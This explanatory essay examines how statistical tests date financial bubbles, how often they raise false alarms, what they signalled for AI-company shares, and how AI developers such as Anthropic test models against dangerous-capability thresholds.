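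With 500 trading days, about two years, the entry threshold is 0.62 and the exit threshold is 3.1. A θ of 0.002 gives a statistic of 1, which is too high for a random walk but too low for a typical bubble. If the statistic stayed at 1, the formula taken literally would date the start of a bubble and then its end soon afterwards. The exit threshold is much less reliable than the entry threshold, because it depends on which kinds of bubble the researchers chose to simulate. In Sarkar and Wells's own simulations, the correct exit threshold is about −0.3 for 500 days and 4.1 for 1,000 days, but their formula gives 3.1 and 3.5. With only two years of data, the rule could date the end of a real bubble too early.

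Daily prices can push the statistic across a threshold for just a few days. Sarkar and Wells therefore say a bubble has started only if the statistic stays above the entry threshold for at least two consecutive months, apart from brief pauses. They say it has ended only if the statistic then stays below the exit threshold for a month. In both cases they record the date of the first crossing.

They do not measure the delay this causes, but the rule sets a minimum. If the statistic crosses on October 1, an analyst cannot declare a bubble until about December 1, although the published chart will show it starting in October. An eight-month bubble is a quarter over before anyone can issue the warning, and a bubble that bursts within six weeks may never trigger one. The statistic also takes time to cross. In one simulated example from Sarkar and Wells, the bubble began 30% of the way through the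 data and ended at 60%, while the test placed the crossings at 30.8% and 65.2%. In a sample of 1,000 trading days, the test would be 8 days late on the start and 52 days late on the end.

The test also allows for only one bubble per share. An analyst who suspects several has to divide the history into periods first, and the results may depend on where the divisions fall.

### No date or probability for the crash

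While a bubble is still growing, a date-stamping test does not estimate when it will end. The end date that the test later assigns may not be the date of a crash, because the test statistic can also fall when prices level off.

In theory, a bubble's growth contains information about the risk of a crash. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) sets out the economics of a *rational bubble*, in which buyers knowingly overpay because they expect to resell at a profit. If buyers are indifferent to risk, the bubble must give them their required return on average, counting the times it bursts. Suppose they require 0.5% a month, and the bubble has a 2% chance of bursting each month, after which it is worth nothing. It must then grow by about 2.6% in every month it survives (1.005 divided by 0.98). The median wait for the crash would be 34 months.

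An analyst can run this calculation backwards, deriving the hazard rate from the growth, only if buyers know the odds, do not mind risk and require exactly the return that the analyst assumes. The analyst would also have to separate the bubble from the rest of the price. Phillips and his co-authors do not attempt this, and a high BSADF shows only that a random walk is a poor description of recent prices.

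A finding that prices are explosive therefore becomes a state claim that can serve as a warning only if an analyst also shows that crashes are markedly more common during or after explosive phases than at other times. This requires counting how often crashes followed earlier booms. Wang and Chen cite research of this kind by Robin Greenwood and colleagues, who found that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but does not necessarily lower the average return. Investors who sold after every such rise would have avoided some crashes but missed some further gains.

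### Explosive prices and overvaluation

Prices can also be explosive for good reasons. A share whose dividend grows steadily forever is worth that dividend divided by the gap between the return investors require and the rate of growth. If the gap is 5%, the share is worth 20 times its dividend. If the gap narrows to 4%, then 3%, then 2%, the share is worth 25, 33 and then 50 times its dividend. The gap shrinks in equal steps, but the price rises by 5, then 8, then 17 times the dividend. If investors were right about growth and the return they required, nobody overpaid at any point.

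Phillips and colleagues accept this. They infer a bubble from explosive prices only on the assumption that dividends and other fundamentals are not explosive, and they note that a changing required return can produce the same pattern. A later fall in prices can also mislead. In an example from Caravello and colleagues, investors learn that dividends will grow unusually fast for a while. The ratio of price to dividends jumps, stays high and drops when growth returns to normal, and an outsider could mistake this for a bubble and its collapse. Caravello and colleagues suggest checking whether dividends became explosive at the same time as prices, which would point to fundamentals. The check is less useful for a young technology, because its dividends may lie far in the future.

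Chen and colleagues assume that a new technology, such as electricity or AI, raises dividend growth a little at first, then more, and then less as its adoption is completed. Investors foresee this, so today's price includes the discounted value of all the extra growth still to come. That value rises quickly during adoption, and the price can become explosive even though it always equals the fundamental value. When the researchers simulated such markets without bubbles, the standard test wrongly indicated a bubble in at least 93% of cases.

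To address this, they estimate how much of the price technology can explain. They measure productivity, investment in information technology and patents, and estimate how prices moved with these measures before the suspected bubble. They then subtract the part of the price that technology explains and test the remainder. But a bubble can also raise investment and patenting, because companies with soaring share prices can easily raise money for both. Subtracting the effect of technology may therefore remove some of the bubble too. If the remainder is still explosive, the evidence for a bubble is fairly strong, provided the estimates are sound. If it is not, the adjustment may have hidden a bubble.

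Date-stamping tests can also miss overvaluation. A share that trades for years at twice its fundamental value, without accelerating, is badly overvalued but not explosive, so a test would give no signal. To measure overvaluation, an analyst needs an estimate of what the share is worth. Wang and Chen propose subtracting the logarithm of the estimated value from the logarithm of the actual price, and tracking this gap alongside the explosiveness tests. The gap is reliable only if the estimate is. If a share trades at $150 and the analyst values it at $100, the share may be overpriced, or the analyst may have left out future earnings that buyers correctly expect.

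## Why date-stamping tests raise false alarms, and how often

Economists still disagree about which booms were bubbles, so researchers cannot use real prices to measure how often a date-stamping test raises a false alarm. They instead run the tests on artificial prices built without a bubble, where every signal is an error. Caravello and colleagues generated 1,000 random walks at each of five lengths. They applied the crossing rule to BSADF, the measure of whether prices are explosive at a given date, using the 5% critical values standard in applied work.

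| Observations | Dates checked | Samples with at least one signal | Samples with 12 or more signals in a row | Average number of episodes per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82 | 71% | 4% | 1.5 |
| 200 | 174 | 84% | 11% | 2.6 |
| 400 | 361 | 92% | 26% | 4.2 |
| 800 | 743 | 97% | 45% | 6.9 |
| 1,600 | 1,513 | 99% | 69% | 11.1 |

With monthly data, twelve signals in a row would indicate a bubble lasting a year. Requiring that many removes nearly all the false alarms from histories of 100 months, but more than two thirds of bubble-free histories of 1,600 months still contain a false alarm lasting a year or longer.

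### Five per cent for each date

The 5% error rate is the chance that a random walk exceeds the critical value in a single month chosen in advance. But an analyst using the crossing rule checks every month. With 82 months, the analyst should expect about four false signals per sample (5% of 82). If the months were independent, the chance of at least one false signal would be 1 − 0.95^82, or 98.5%.

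The actual figure is 71% because the dates are not independent. A window that ends in April contains almost the same prices as one that ends in March, so false signals tend to come in runs. In the samples of 100, the four expected signals form only one or two episodes on average, and 29% of samples have none. Clustering makes false alarms rarer but more convincing, since a signal that lasts for months looks less like an accident. The samples of 1,600 average about 76 false signals, in 11 episodes of nearly seven months each. These long episodes are partly why a minimum duration gives less protection in a long history.

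Checking GSADF, the statistic for the whole sample, before dating any bubbles limits false alarms. When Caravello and colleagues tested this two-step procedure with corrected critical values for GSADF, it produced a false episode in only about 5% of samples at every length. The check is a good safeguard for a historian, but passing it does not make the individual dates trustworthy. In the few samples of length 1,600 that wrongly passed, the crossing rule dated about 14 episodes each.

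The defenders can also point to a proof by Phillips and colleagues that, in very large samples, the rule finds the right dates and false alarms disappear, provided that the critical values rise with the sample size at a suitable rate. Phillips and colleagues also remarked that in practice it is often convenient to fix the significance level at something like 5%, and most applied researchers have done so. The proof is sound, but it does not cover this fixed-level version of the rule. An analyst with 400 months of prices also can't use a result about very large samples to decide how high to set the threshold.

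### Prices that drift upwards

Repeated checking would cause false alarms even if prices behaved as the test assumes, and prices often do not. The standard critical values are calculated from random walks with almost no drift, but share prices and dividends tend to rise over the long run.

Over a limited period, a random walk without drift tends to look as if it kept returning to an average, so the estimate of θ usually falls below zero. Strong drift removes this bias, making the estimate about as likely to be above zero as below. The test statistic therefore exceeds a given critical value more often, even without a bubble.

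Caravello and colleagues measured the effect with artificial share prices that always equalled their fundamental value. Dividends grew by about 0.1% a month, with random monthly movements of about 1%, a pattern modelled on the S&P 500. The trend accumulates in proportion to time and the random movements in proportion to the square root of time, so the two are about equal after 100 months, and the trend is four times as large after 1,600 months. At the 5% level, GSADF wrongly indicated a bubble in 7% of samples of 100 months and 26% of samples of 1,600. SADF, the version with a fixed starting point, did so in 8% and 29%.

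In another of their experiments, expected dividend growth also varied from month to month, and prices rose and fell with it. More than half of any change disappeared within a month, yet the rate of false bubble detections in 800-month samples reached 19% for GSADF and 26% for SADF. These figures do not isolate the effect of changing growth, because average growth was also higher than in the first experiment. All of them are error rates for a single test of the whole sample, and an analyst who then searches every date also faces the problem of repeated checking.

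### Volatility that rises

Rising volatility can also make a random walk look like a bubble. Harvey, Leybourne and colleagues (2015), in *Tests for Explosive Financial Bubbles in the Presence of Non-stationary Volatility*, measured how often this causes false alarms in SADF. They simulated random walks of 200 observations and compared the standard test with one that used the wild bootstrap to correct for changing volatility. Both tests were set to raise false alarms 5% of the time.

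| Volatility | False bubbles, standard test | False bubbles, wild bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5% | 4% |
| Trebles halfway through | 37% | 7% |
| Rises sixfold halfway through | 62% | 7% |
| Rises sixfold for the middle fifth only | 53% | 8% |
| Climbs steadily to six times its starting level | 39% | 5% |
| Falls to a sixth halfway through | 3% | 3% |

Changes in volatility cause extra false alarms only when volatility rises, and a threefold rise is realistic. Harvey and colleagues cite studies of share indices in which the variance of returns was about ten times higher in some periods than in others. Volatility is the square root of variance, so it was slightly more than three times higher.

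They also measured how much the bootstrap reduces *power*, the chance of detecting a real bubble. They added a bubble that grew by 4% per period for 40 of the 200 periods. With constant volatility, the standard test detected it 64% of the time and the bootstrap test 62%, so the bootstrap loses little power when the correction isn't needed. When volatility rose sixfold halfway through, the standard test signalled a bubble in 82% of samples and the bootstrap test in 31%. The standard test's rate was higher because it raises more false alarms, signalling a bubble in 62% of samples that have none. When the researchers adjusted it to raise as few false alarms as the bootstrap test, its detection rate also fell to 31%, so the lower rate comes from the volatility rather than the bootstrap.

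The correction can change conclusions about real prices. For weekly prices of seven commodities between 2000 and 2013, including oil, gold and copper, the standard test indicated a bubble in all seven at the 1% level. The simpler of the two bootstrap versions indicated none at the 1% level, and only those in Brent oil, silver and copper at the 5% level.

Harvey, Leybourne and colleagues prove in *A New Heteroskedasticity-Robust Test for Explosive Bubbles* (2024) that the usual critical values apply in large samples once an analyst has removed changing volatility from the data, so their test needs no bootstrap. They estimate volatility at each date from price changes before and after it. A regulator has no later data for the current month, so the estimate is likely to be least reliable for the month he most needs to assess.

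### Correcting for drift and repeated checks

A bootstrap can also reproduce the drift in the data. When Caravello and colleagues tried this, GSADF's false alarm rate fell from above the intended 5% to between 1% and 3%. They report that Monschang and Wilfling (2021) also found bootstrap versions of these tests too strict, in simulations with a weaker drift. An overly strict test is likely to miss more bubbles.

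They correct this with *calibration*, which means measuring a procedure's actual error rate and adjusting its nominal level until the actual rate matches the intended one. They make 1,000 artificial, bubble-free copies of the data, then 500 copies of each copy, and use the second set to measure how often the bootstrap test errs on the first. This brought GSADF's error rate to between 3% and 7%. The procedure takes a lot of computing time, requiring about 33 billion regressions for 400 months of prices.

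Calibrating the crossing rule takes less computation because it needs only one set of copies. The analyst runs the whole rule on each copy and tightens the level for individual dates until only 5% of the copies contain a run of twelve signals. In random walks of 1,600 observations, this calibration reduced the share with a false year-long bubble from 66% to 4%.

An even simpler method is to lower the significance level for each date by a formula. With 400 observations, Caravello and colleagues cut it from 5% to about 0.25%, and the share of samples with a false run of twelve signals fell to under 1%. The bootstrap that Phillips and Shi designed for repeated checks left 18% of samples with a false run of twelve and 44% with a run of four. This comparison puts the bootstrap at a slight disadvantage, because it controls the error over a chosen number of checks, which was set to 24 here, while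 the rule was applied to 361 dates.

Calibration can also remove episodes that many economists consider real. Using the logarithm of S&P 500 prices from 1927 to 2020, Caravello and colleagues found at least two explosive episodes of a year or more with ordinary 5% thresholds, one in the 1950s and one in the late 1990s. With calibrated thresholds they found none, and no run of signals lasted more than five months. The late-1990s boom may not have been explosive in this sense, or the stricter rule may have missed it. Their simulations of the rule cannot show which, because they contained no bubbles and so measured only false alarms.

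Using data other than prices may recover some of the lost power. Astill, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Using covariates to improve the efficacy of univariate bubble detection methods*, added information such as corporate bond yields to the regression. In most cases, the test would then have detected the bubbles that preceded the 1987 and 2000 crashes significantly earlier than it would have with prices alone.

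### Monitoring with a known error rate

A regulator who checks the market every month needs to know how the chance of a false alarm grows with repeated checks. *Real-Time Monitoring for Explosive Financial Bubbles* (Astill, Harvey and colleagues, 2018) presents a scheme that lets him calculate this. He first chooses a training period that he believes was free of bubbles and, for each month in it, calculates a measure of explosiveness from a short window of price changes. He then calculates the same measure every new month and declares a bubble if it exceeds the highest value from the training period.

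The error rate follows from a simple argument. If there is no bubble, the highest value in the combined history is equally likely to fall in any month. The chance that it falls in the monitoring period, causing a false alarm, is therefore about

(months monitored) ÷ (months monitored + months in training),

counting only months for which the measure exists. With 228 training months, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5% after 12 months of monitoring, 10% after about 25 months and 50% after 19 years. A regulator who wants to stay below 5% must stop after a year, or accept a higher rate and say so. The argument does not require constant volatility, and in simulations the error rate stayed close to the formula when volatility changed.

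The scheme has drawbacks. A regulator with only ten years of usable history can monitor for about six months before the chance of a false alarm reaches 5%. An undetected bubble in the training period raises the record, which makes false alarms rarer but may cause the regulator to miss a real bubble. The regulator must also choose a window length. Astill and colleagues found that short windows detect a bubble sooner, while long ones are more likely to have detected it by the time it ends. They also tried raising an alarm only after a longer run of high values than any in the training period, which tends to delay detection at the start of a bubble.

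Some of the delay in detection was avoidable. In *Real-time monitoring procedures for early detection of bubbles*, Whitehouse, Harvey and Leybourne (2025) noticed that the original measure divides by a quantity that grows during a bubble, so the measure can't exceed the square root of the window's length (about 3.2 for ten months), however fast prices accelerate. They replaced the divisor with one that grows less during a bubble. This change kept the false-alarm rate the same in large samples and led to much earlier detection in their simulations.

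Regulators who want to monitor prices for decades can use CUSUM schemes, which track how far prices have moved since monitoring began and limit the chance of a false alarm over a long horizon. Whitehouse and colleagues warn that these schemes can have a low chance of detecting a real bubble. Their false-alarm rate also depends on their assumptions. In simulations by Astill and colleagues, an early version raised too many false alarms when volatility increased.

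### What an alarm is worth

The chance that an alarm is right depends on the test's false-alarm rate, its hit rate (the share of real bubbles it detects), and the base rate of bubbles. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 markets have had a bubble in the period studied, and that the test detects 80 of them. If it also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 900 markets, there are 45 false alarms and 80 correct ones, so an alarm means a 64% chance of a bubble. If the false-alarm rate is 71%, as it was for the crossing rule with 100 observations, there are 639 false alarms, and an alarm means an 11% chance of a bubble, barely higher than the 10% chance before the alarm.

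| False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 71% | 80 | 639 | 11% |

A better hit rate would hardly help the loose rule, because even if it detected all 100 bubbles, only 14% of its alarms would be right. If calibration reduced the stricter rule's hit rate from 80% to 50% while keeping its false alarm rate at 5%, 53% of its alarms would still be right, but it would miss 50 bubbles instead of 20. A central bank that fears a crash far more than an unnecessary investigation might reasonably prefer the looser rule, as long as it treats an alarm as a reason to look further and not as a finding.

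An analyst who searches a whole history and reports a 5% error rate is giving the rate for a different test from the one they ran. Analysts should report the error rate for the whole programme of testing, including every date, market and version of the test that could have led to an announcement. Otherwise readers will mistake an 11% chance for a 64% one.

The same arithmetic applies to people who test AI models repeatedly. Suppose an evaluator checks five models a year for ten dangerous abilities, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If no model has any of the abilities and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the year is 92%. Lowering the rate for each check to 0.1% would reduce the yearly chance to about 5%, but the evaluator would probably miss more models that are dangerous.

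Retesting can also hide a danger. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing a safety test by luck, and its developer may adjust the test and try again until the model passes. If the attempts are independent, the model has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A developer who reports only the successful attempt would be quoting a 10% error rate for a procedure whose error rate is 41%.

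## What the tests signalled in real markets, including AI shares

Simulated prices can show how often a test errs, but finding out what prices did after a signal requires real markets. Phillips and colleagues first tried their date-stamping tests on the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology shares, and dated the start of its 1990s bubble to June 1995. Sarkar and Wells, whose version allows for changing volatility, put the start in early April of that year. The index peaked in March 2000, almost five years later.

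The Nasdaq rose from about 1,000 in 1995 to just over 5,000 at its peak, then lost 78% of its value by October 2002, according to the rounded figures in *The speculative tech bubbles of US artificial intelligence sector* (Maghyereh and Awartani, 2025). An investor who sold at the signal missed a fivefold rise, and even at the bottom, about 1,100, the index was no lower than when she sold. She could still have come out ahead of someone who held the shares throughout, because at 4% interest her 1,000 would have grown to about 1,330 by October 2002. But she would have had far more if she had sold in early 2000.

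Sarkar and Wells count their earlier start date as an advantage for monitoring. It may help a regulator who wants to know when the market's behaviour changed, but for an investor it moves the signal two months further from the peak. The end date would have been more useful to the investor. Both tests put it in September 2000, six months after the peak and two years before the trough.

Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gave a better-known warning in his speech *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society* (December 5, 1996). He asked how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that the remark had a dramatic effect on traders, although it took up only a few words of an 18-page speech. The Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, had already advised him that such comments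 were "likely to backfire and hurt your credibility", according to the R Street Institute's *Alan Greenspan’s ‘irrational exuberance,’ then and now*.

Greenspan spoke a year and a half after the bubble began, according to the tests, and more than three years before it peaked. By 1999, anyone who had treated his remark as advice to sell had reason to feel misled. But such a judgement could still give a central banker a reason to act early, whatever the date of the crash. An economist told the Los Angeles Times that if share prices kept climbing until spring, Greenspan would be unable to raise interest rates without crashing the market.

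### American shares since 1871

Estimating how often a signal precedes a crash requires more than one boom. Phillips and colleagues ran their flexible-start test on the S&P 500's monthly price-dividend ratio from 1871 to 2010. They list seven episodes after 1900 that lasted about half a year or more, and several shorter ones, including one in 1974. The table sorts the seven longer episodes and the 1974 one by what prices did during and after the signal.

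| Episode | Dates of the signal | Prices during the signal | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking panic of 1907 | Sept 1907 – Feb 1908 | Falling | Recovery |
| Crash of 1917 | Aug 1917 – Apr 1918 | Falling | Recovery |
| Late-1920s boom | Nov 1928 – Sept 1929 | Rising | Crash, 11 months after the signal began |
| Postwar boom | Sept 1954 – Apr 1956 | Rising | No comparable crash |
| Crash of 1974 | July – Dec 1974 | Falling | Recovery |
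| Mid-1980s boom | Mar 1986 – Sept 1987 | Rising | Crash, 19 months after the signal began |
| Dot-com boom | July 1995 – Aug 2001 | Rising, then falling | Peak 56 months after the signal began |
| Subprime crisis | Oct 2008 – Apr 2009 | Falling | Recovery |

In half of these episodes, prices were already collapsing when the signal began. The test can respond to a collapse because the regression detects changes that grow as the price moves away from its starting level, and falls can accelerate too. If a ratio goes 100, 98, 95, 91, 85, the larger falls follow the lower levels, and θ is 0.43, well above zero. Phillips and colleagues count the ability to pick out collapses as a strength. It is useful to a historian, but an investor who took the October 2008 signal as a warning of a coming crash would have sold near the bottom.

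Three of the four signals that began while prices were rising came before a crash. The waits of 11, 19 and 56 months vary too much to help anyone choose a date, and four cases are too few to estimate a hazard rate.

Phillips and colleagues also point out that their episodes match well-known crises, but this is weaker support than it seems. Caravello and colleagues, using ordinary 5% thresholds, found an average of 11 false episodes in random walks of about the same length. Phillips and colleagues cite 60 crises since the 17th century, or roughly one every six or seven years, so a false signal has a fair chance of falling near one. Their test of the whole series is better evidence, with a statistic of 4.21. Random walks exceed 3.31 only 1% of the time, although the long upward drift of share prices may account for part of the excess.

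The list of episodes also depends on the test's settings. Requiring a bubble to last more than a year removes the 11-month episode before the crash of 1929. Including three earlier price changes in the regression adds two episodes, in 1945–46 and 1969–70. The older test, which has a fixed starting point, finds only a recovery in 1879–80 and the dot-com boom, so it misses the 1929 and 1987 episodes.

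### How often a boom ends in a crash

Researchers can collect more cases by studying industries instead of the whole market. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017; final version 2019) did this in answer to Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate who doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance. It found 40 booms between 1928 and 2012 in which an American industry's shares had at least doubled in two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market. The shares also had to have gained at least 50% over five years, to exclude mere recoveries. The paper defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from a peak within two years of the industry first meeting these conditions.

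Of the 40 industries, 21 crashed. The share that crashed rose steeply with the size of the boom, and the same pattern held in a second sample from 31 other countries.

| Minimum rise over two years | Crashed within two years, United States | Crashed within two years, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 36% |
| 100% | 53% | 50% |
| 150% | 80% | 67% |
| All periods, with or without a boom | 14% | 24% |

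This warning specifies a state that anyone can check, a precisely defined harm, a horizon and a probability, but not the date of the crash. If the hazard is constant over the two years, a 53% chance of a crash corresponds to a hazard rate of about 38% a year, compared with 7.5% for an average industry. Someone who calls an industry dangerous after its shares have doubled can therefore estimate the danger and compare it with the usual level.

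The same data show why the warning is a poor guide to selling. The industries that crashed lost an average of 42% over the two years, and the other 19 gained an average of 46%, so the average return across all 40 was about zero, in line with the market. Health shares doubled between April 1976 and April 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for three more years. Even in the booms that crashed, prices rose by another 30% on average before the peak, which came about six months after the industry first met the conditions. The delay varied widely. The dot-com boom met the conditions 23 months before its peak in Germany, but in the same month as its peak in Switzerland. Waiting for the fall to begin was also risky, since 17 of the 21 crashes included a month in which the industry lost at least 20%.

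The percentages are less certain than they look. Even if the 40 booms had been independent, the true chance of a crash could plausibly lie anywhere between 38% and 67%. The real range is wider because the booms were not independent. Four were technology industries in the late 1990s, and several others belonged to the boom of the 1920s. The 80% figure is also uncertain because it is based on only 15 booms.

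Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, extended the American sample to 2024 and repeated the exercise on industries from 1871 to 1938. They too found that average returns after a boom were unremarkable and that crashes were more common than usual. But among industries that had doubled within a year, further booms were also more common. They conclude that a boom signals high volatility, which makes large moves more likely in both directions.

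Greenwood and colleagues offer a partial answer. Among industries with similar past volatility, they found that those that had boomed were still much more likely to crash, and that larger booms did not make a further large gain more likely. The two studies define booms differently, so both may be right. The disagreement matters little to someone who wants to warn of a crash, because both studies found a higher risk of one after a boom. It matters more to an investor weighing the possible gains against that risk.

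Neither study measures how often a crash follows a signal from a date-stamping test. Greenwood and colleagues come close, because they examined acceleration, meaning how abruptly the price rose. Booms that crashed had accelerated more than booms that did not, which gives some reason to think that explosive growth indicates risk that the size of the rise alone does not. Heavy issuance of new shares and rising volatility also helped to predict crashes, but in the United States sales growth did not.

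### AI shares

Sarkar and Wells applied the older fixed-start test and their own version to twelve large companies involved in AI. For 2022 to 2026, the older test signals a bubble in eleven, all but Tesla. Their version signals bubbles in six: Alphabet (Google's parent), Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron, Palantir and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the most advanced AI chips. They date a bubble in TSMC from September 2025 and bubbles in Alphabet and Micron from October 2025. All three were still under way when the data ended in 2026. They find no bubble in the Nasdaq index as a whole between 2020 and 2026.

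They reject the older test's result partly because they find it implausible that almost every company was in a bubble. The older test also signals a bubble in ten of the eleven companies with enough data in 2018–2020, while their test signals one only in Tesla. Their simulations are a better argument for the new test, since a selective test can still pick the wrong companies. Across a range of artificial bubbles, the new test identified the start in 64% to 98% of cases and the older test in 53% to 96%, so the new test did not become more selective by missing real bubbles.

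The six signals vary in strength. Sarkar and Wells also calculated a 95% confidence interval for each company's growth rate, and only Micron's interval lies entirely in the explosive range. For most of the others, the data are still compatible with a random walk.

Their dates for Nvidia are also inconsistent. In the main text they date the bubble from November 2023 to September 2024, but two of their charts show it running from January to August 2024. They call Nvidia the sharpest validation of their method because the bubble began just after surprisingly good earnings in November 2023, which fits only the dates in the main text. Neither end date marked a lasting crash. Nvidia's shares rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, two months after the later end date.

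Maghyereh and Awartani applied the flexible-start test to twelve companies from 2014 to January 2025. Sarkar and Wells also tested eight of these companies. Maghyereh and Awartani found bubbles in eight of the twelve at the 5% level, including Apple, Amazon and Meta, but Sarkar and Wells classified none of those three as having a bubble. The difference comes partly from the method and partly from the period. Maghyereh and Awartani say they tested the logarithm of the ratio of dividends to price, but Tesla, Amazon and Netflix paid no dividends, and zero has no logarithm, so the results for those companies are hard to interpret.

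Even if every test agreed on a signal, it would not show that buyers were overpaying. Sarkar and Wells link Micron's rise to investors realising that its high-bandwidth memory was a scarce input for AI. Scarcity can raise a company's profits for years. Wang and Chen note that Nvidia reported revenue of $81.6 billion in one quarter. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts. They are more suspicious of private AI developers and data-centre projects, which have no daily share price to test.

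Comparisons with past bubbles are also inconclusive. *Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?* (Ren and Reinicke, 2026) reports research by Michael Hartnett, a Bank of America strategist, on ten bubbles since 1900. On average, the bubbles lasted two and a half years and gained 244%. By January 2026 the AI rally was in its third year, and the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, had gained 130%. This comparison doesn't show that the rally was overdue to end, because a list of famous bubbles leaves out the booms that never crashed.

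Goetzmann and colleagues' record of the whole American market includes those booms. The S&P 500 had risen 79% in the three years to January 2026. Their long-run index of large American companies shows 158 months since 1792 in which prices had risen at least 75% over the previous three years. Within five years, prices had lost the entire gain after 29 of those months and risen by another 75% after 30. Many of the 158 months belong to the same few booms, so these figures are only a rough guide, and they don't support a confident prediction in either direction.

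### What a fall in AI shares would show

A fall in AI shares after one of these signals would be easy to misread, because chip shares usually move more than the market in both directions and would probably fall further in any sell-off. If chip shares lost a quarter of their value within two months and the Nasdaq lost an eighth, that pattern alone would be weak evidence of a chip bubble, even though it would seem to support Sarkar and Wells, who found four of their six signals in chip companies and no bubble in the Nasdaq.

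A fairer check would compare the six companies Sarkar and Wells singled out with the six they did not. If the first group fell much further, even after allowing for its greater volatility, the signals would have carried some information about risk.

A fall of a quarter would not be a crash by Greenwood and colleagues' definition either, which requires a fall of 40% from the peak. The shares would have to lose another fifth of their remaining value to meet it. Sarkar and Wells gave no horizon for their signals. With the two-year horizon used in *Bubbles for Fama*, the periods for the three latest bubbles end in September and October 2027.

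Neither a crash nor a recovery would prove whether there had been a bubble. If companies build fewer data centres than investors had reason to expect, chip companies will earn less, and their shares will be worth less even if nobody overpaid before. Sarkar and Wells's claim is about how prices behaved up to the spring of 2026, and other researchers can check it by repeating the calculation on the same prices.

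A share price reflects the profits investors expect, so a bubble in AI shares is not evidence about whether AI systems are dangerous. Internet shares crashed after March 2000, but the internet still became central to the economy. If someone used a company's model to make a weapon, most of the harm would fall on people other than its shareholders. It would affect the share price only as far as investors expected courts, regulators or customers to make the company pay. A crash could leave developers with less money for training new models and for safety research, but it would not change what the models already in use can do.

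## How AI developers and outside evaluators decide that a system is dangerous

AI developers test their models to judge whether they are dangerous. A developer first describes how a model could contribute to a catastrophe (a *threat model*), then sets a capability threshold at the level of ability that would make this a serious possibility. Nobody can safely observe that ability directly, so the developer chooses tests to stand in for it. Experts interpret the results, and the developer declares whether the model has crossed the threshold. This declaration determines which safeguards the model needs.

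One of the threat models in Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 is a well-resourced team developing a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. (Claude Fable 5.1, the version for the general public, is the same model with stricter safeguards.) Anthropic thinks the main barrier for such a team is the scarcity of world-leading specialists, so a model crosses the threshold for this threat, called CB-2, if it could do the work of one.

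One proxy for this ability was a design task in which the model studied measurements of some RNA sequences, predicted the measurements of others, and designed new sequences to score as highly as possible. The company Dyno Therapeutics had given the same task to 57 people from the leading edge of the American job market, and Mythos 5.1 matched the best of them. Anthropic regards success at this task as necessary for CB-2 but not sufficient. A model that passes may still lack the judgement it would need to replace a specialist.

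Anthropic therefore relied more on people. Experts in biological and chemical defence worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated it 3, on a par with a knowledgeable specialist, and another rated it 0. In a separate exercise, biologists used the model to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from those of other biologists, and the best team of non-specialists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests the model can make up for much of a specialist's knowledge.

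Anthropic nevertheless declared that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2. It cited the model's lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgement, badly calibrated estimates and occasional misreporting of published findings. It still gave the model tighter biological safeguards than it had given weaker models.

In this procedure, developers and evaluators judge what a team could do with the model now, so they don't need to predict when harm will come. A critic can dispute their verdict by testing the same model again.

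### How strong the biological verdict is

Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but they criticised how Anthropic reached that conclusion. They estimated that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important tests, with only three rating the model's help with chemical weapons.

A panel that small can miss a rating that many experts would give. Suppose nine experts rate a model and none gives it a 4. Even if 28% of all qualified experts would have given it a 4, there would be a 5% chance of drawing nine who would not. With thirty experts and no 4s, the same 5% chance would correspond to about 10% of qualified experts.

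The reviewers also suspected that the model could do better than Anthropic's test had shown. People had two to three hours for the RNA task. The model had two hours of computing tools and a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), worth about $50 at the public price. The reviewers estimated that the people had received two to ten times more resources. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure when Anthropic gave it 24 hours, two million tokens and reports on eight earlier attempts. This gives the reviewers' suspicion some support, although the reports may explain part of the improvement. A higher score would not have changed the verdict by itself, because Anthropic already accepted that the model matched the best people at this task.

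Members of the expert panel mostly used an earlier version of the model, without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were more pronounced in this version than in the released one, which would make the panel more likely to miss a real danger. Anthropic is therefore modestly less confident in the verdict.

The reviewers' most serious criticism was that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of its conclusion about biological risk. External experts took part in the tests, but the company chose them, interpreted their ratings and announced the conclusion. More experts would make the ratings less noisy, but an outsider with access to the unpublished evidence would still have to check whether the conclusion follows from the ratings.

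### Claude Opus 4 and the failed rule-out

Anthropic's verdict on CB-2 is a *rule-out claim*, a statement that the evidence is enough to conclude that a model has not reached a threshold. In May 2025, the company could not make such a claim about Claude Opus 4.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed the company to release a model with baseline protections, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), if the model's abilities were sufficiently far below the policy's thresholds. A model that had passed a threshold needed the stronger ASL-3 protections. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

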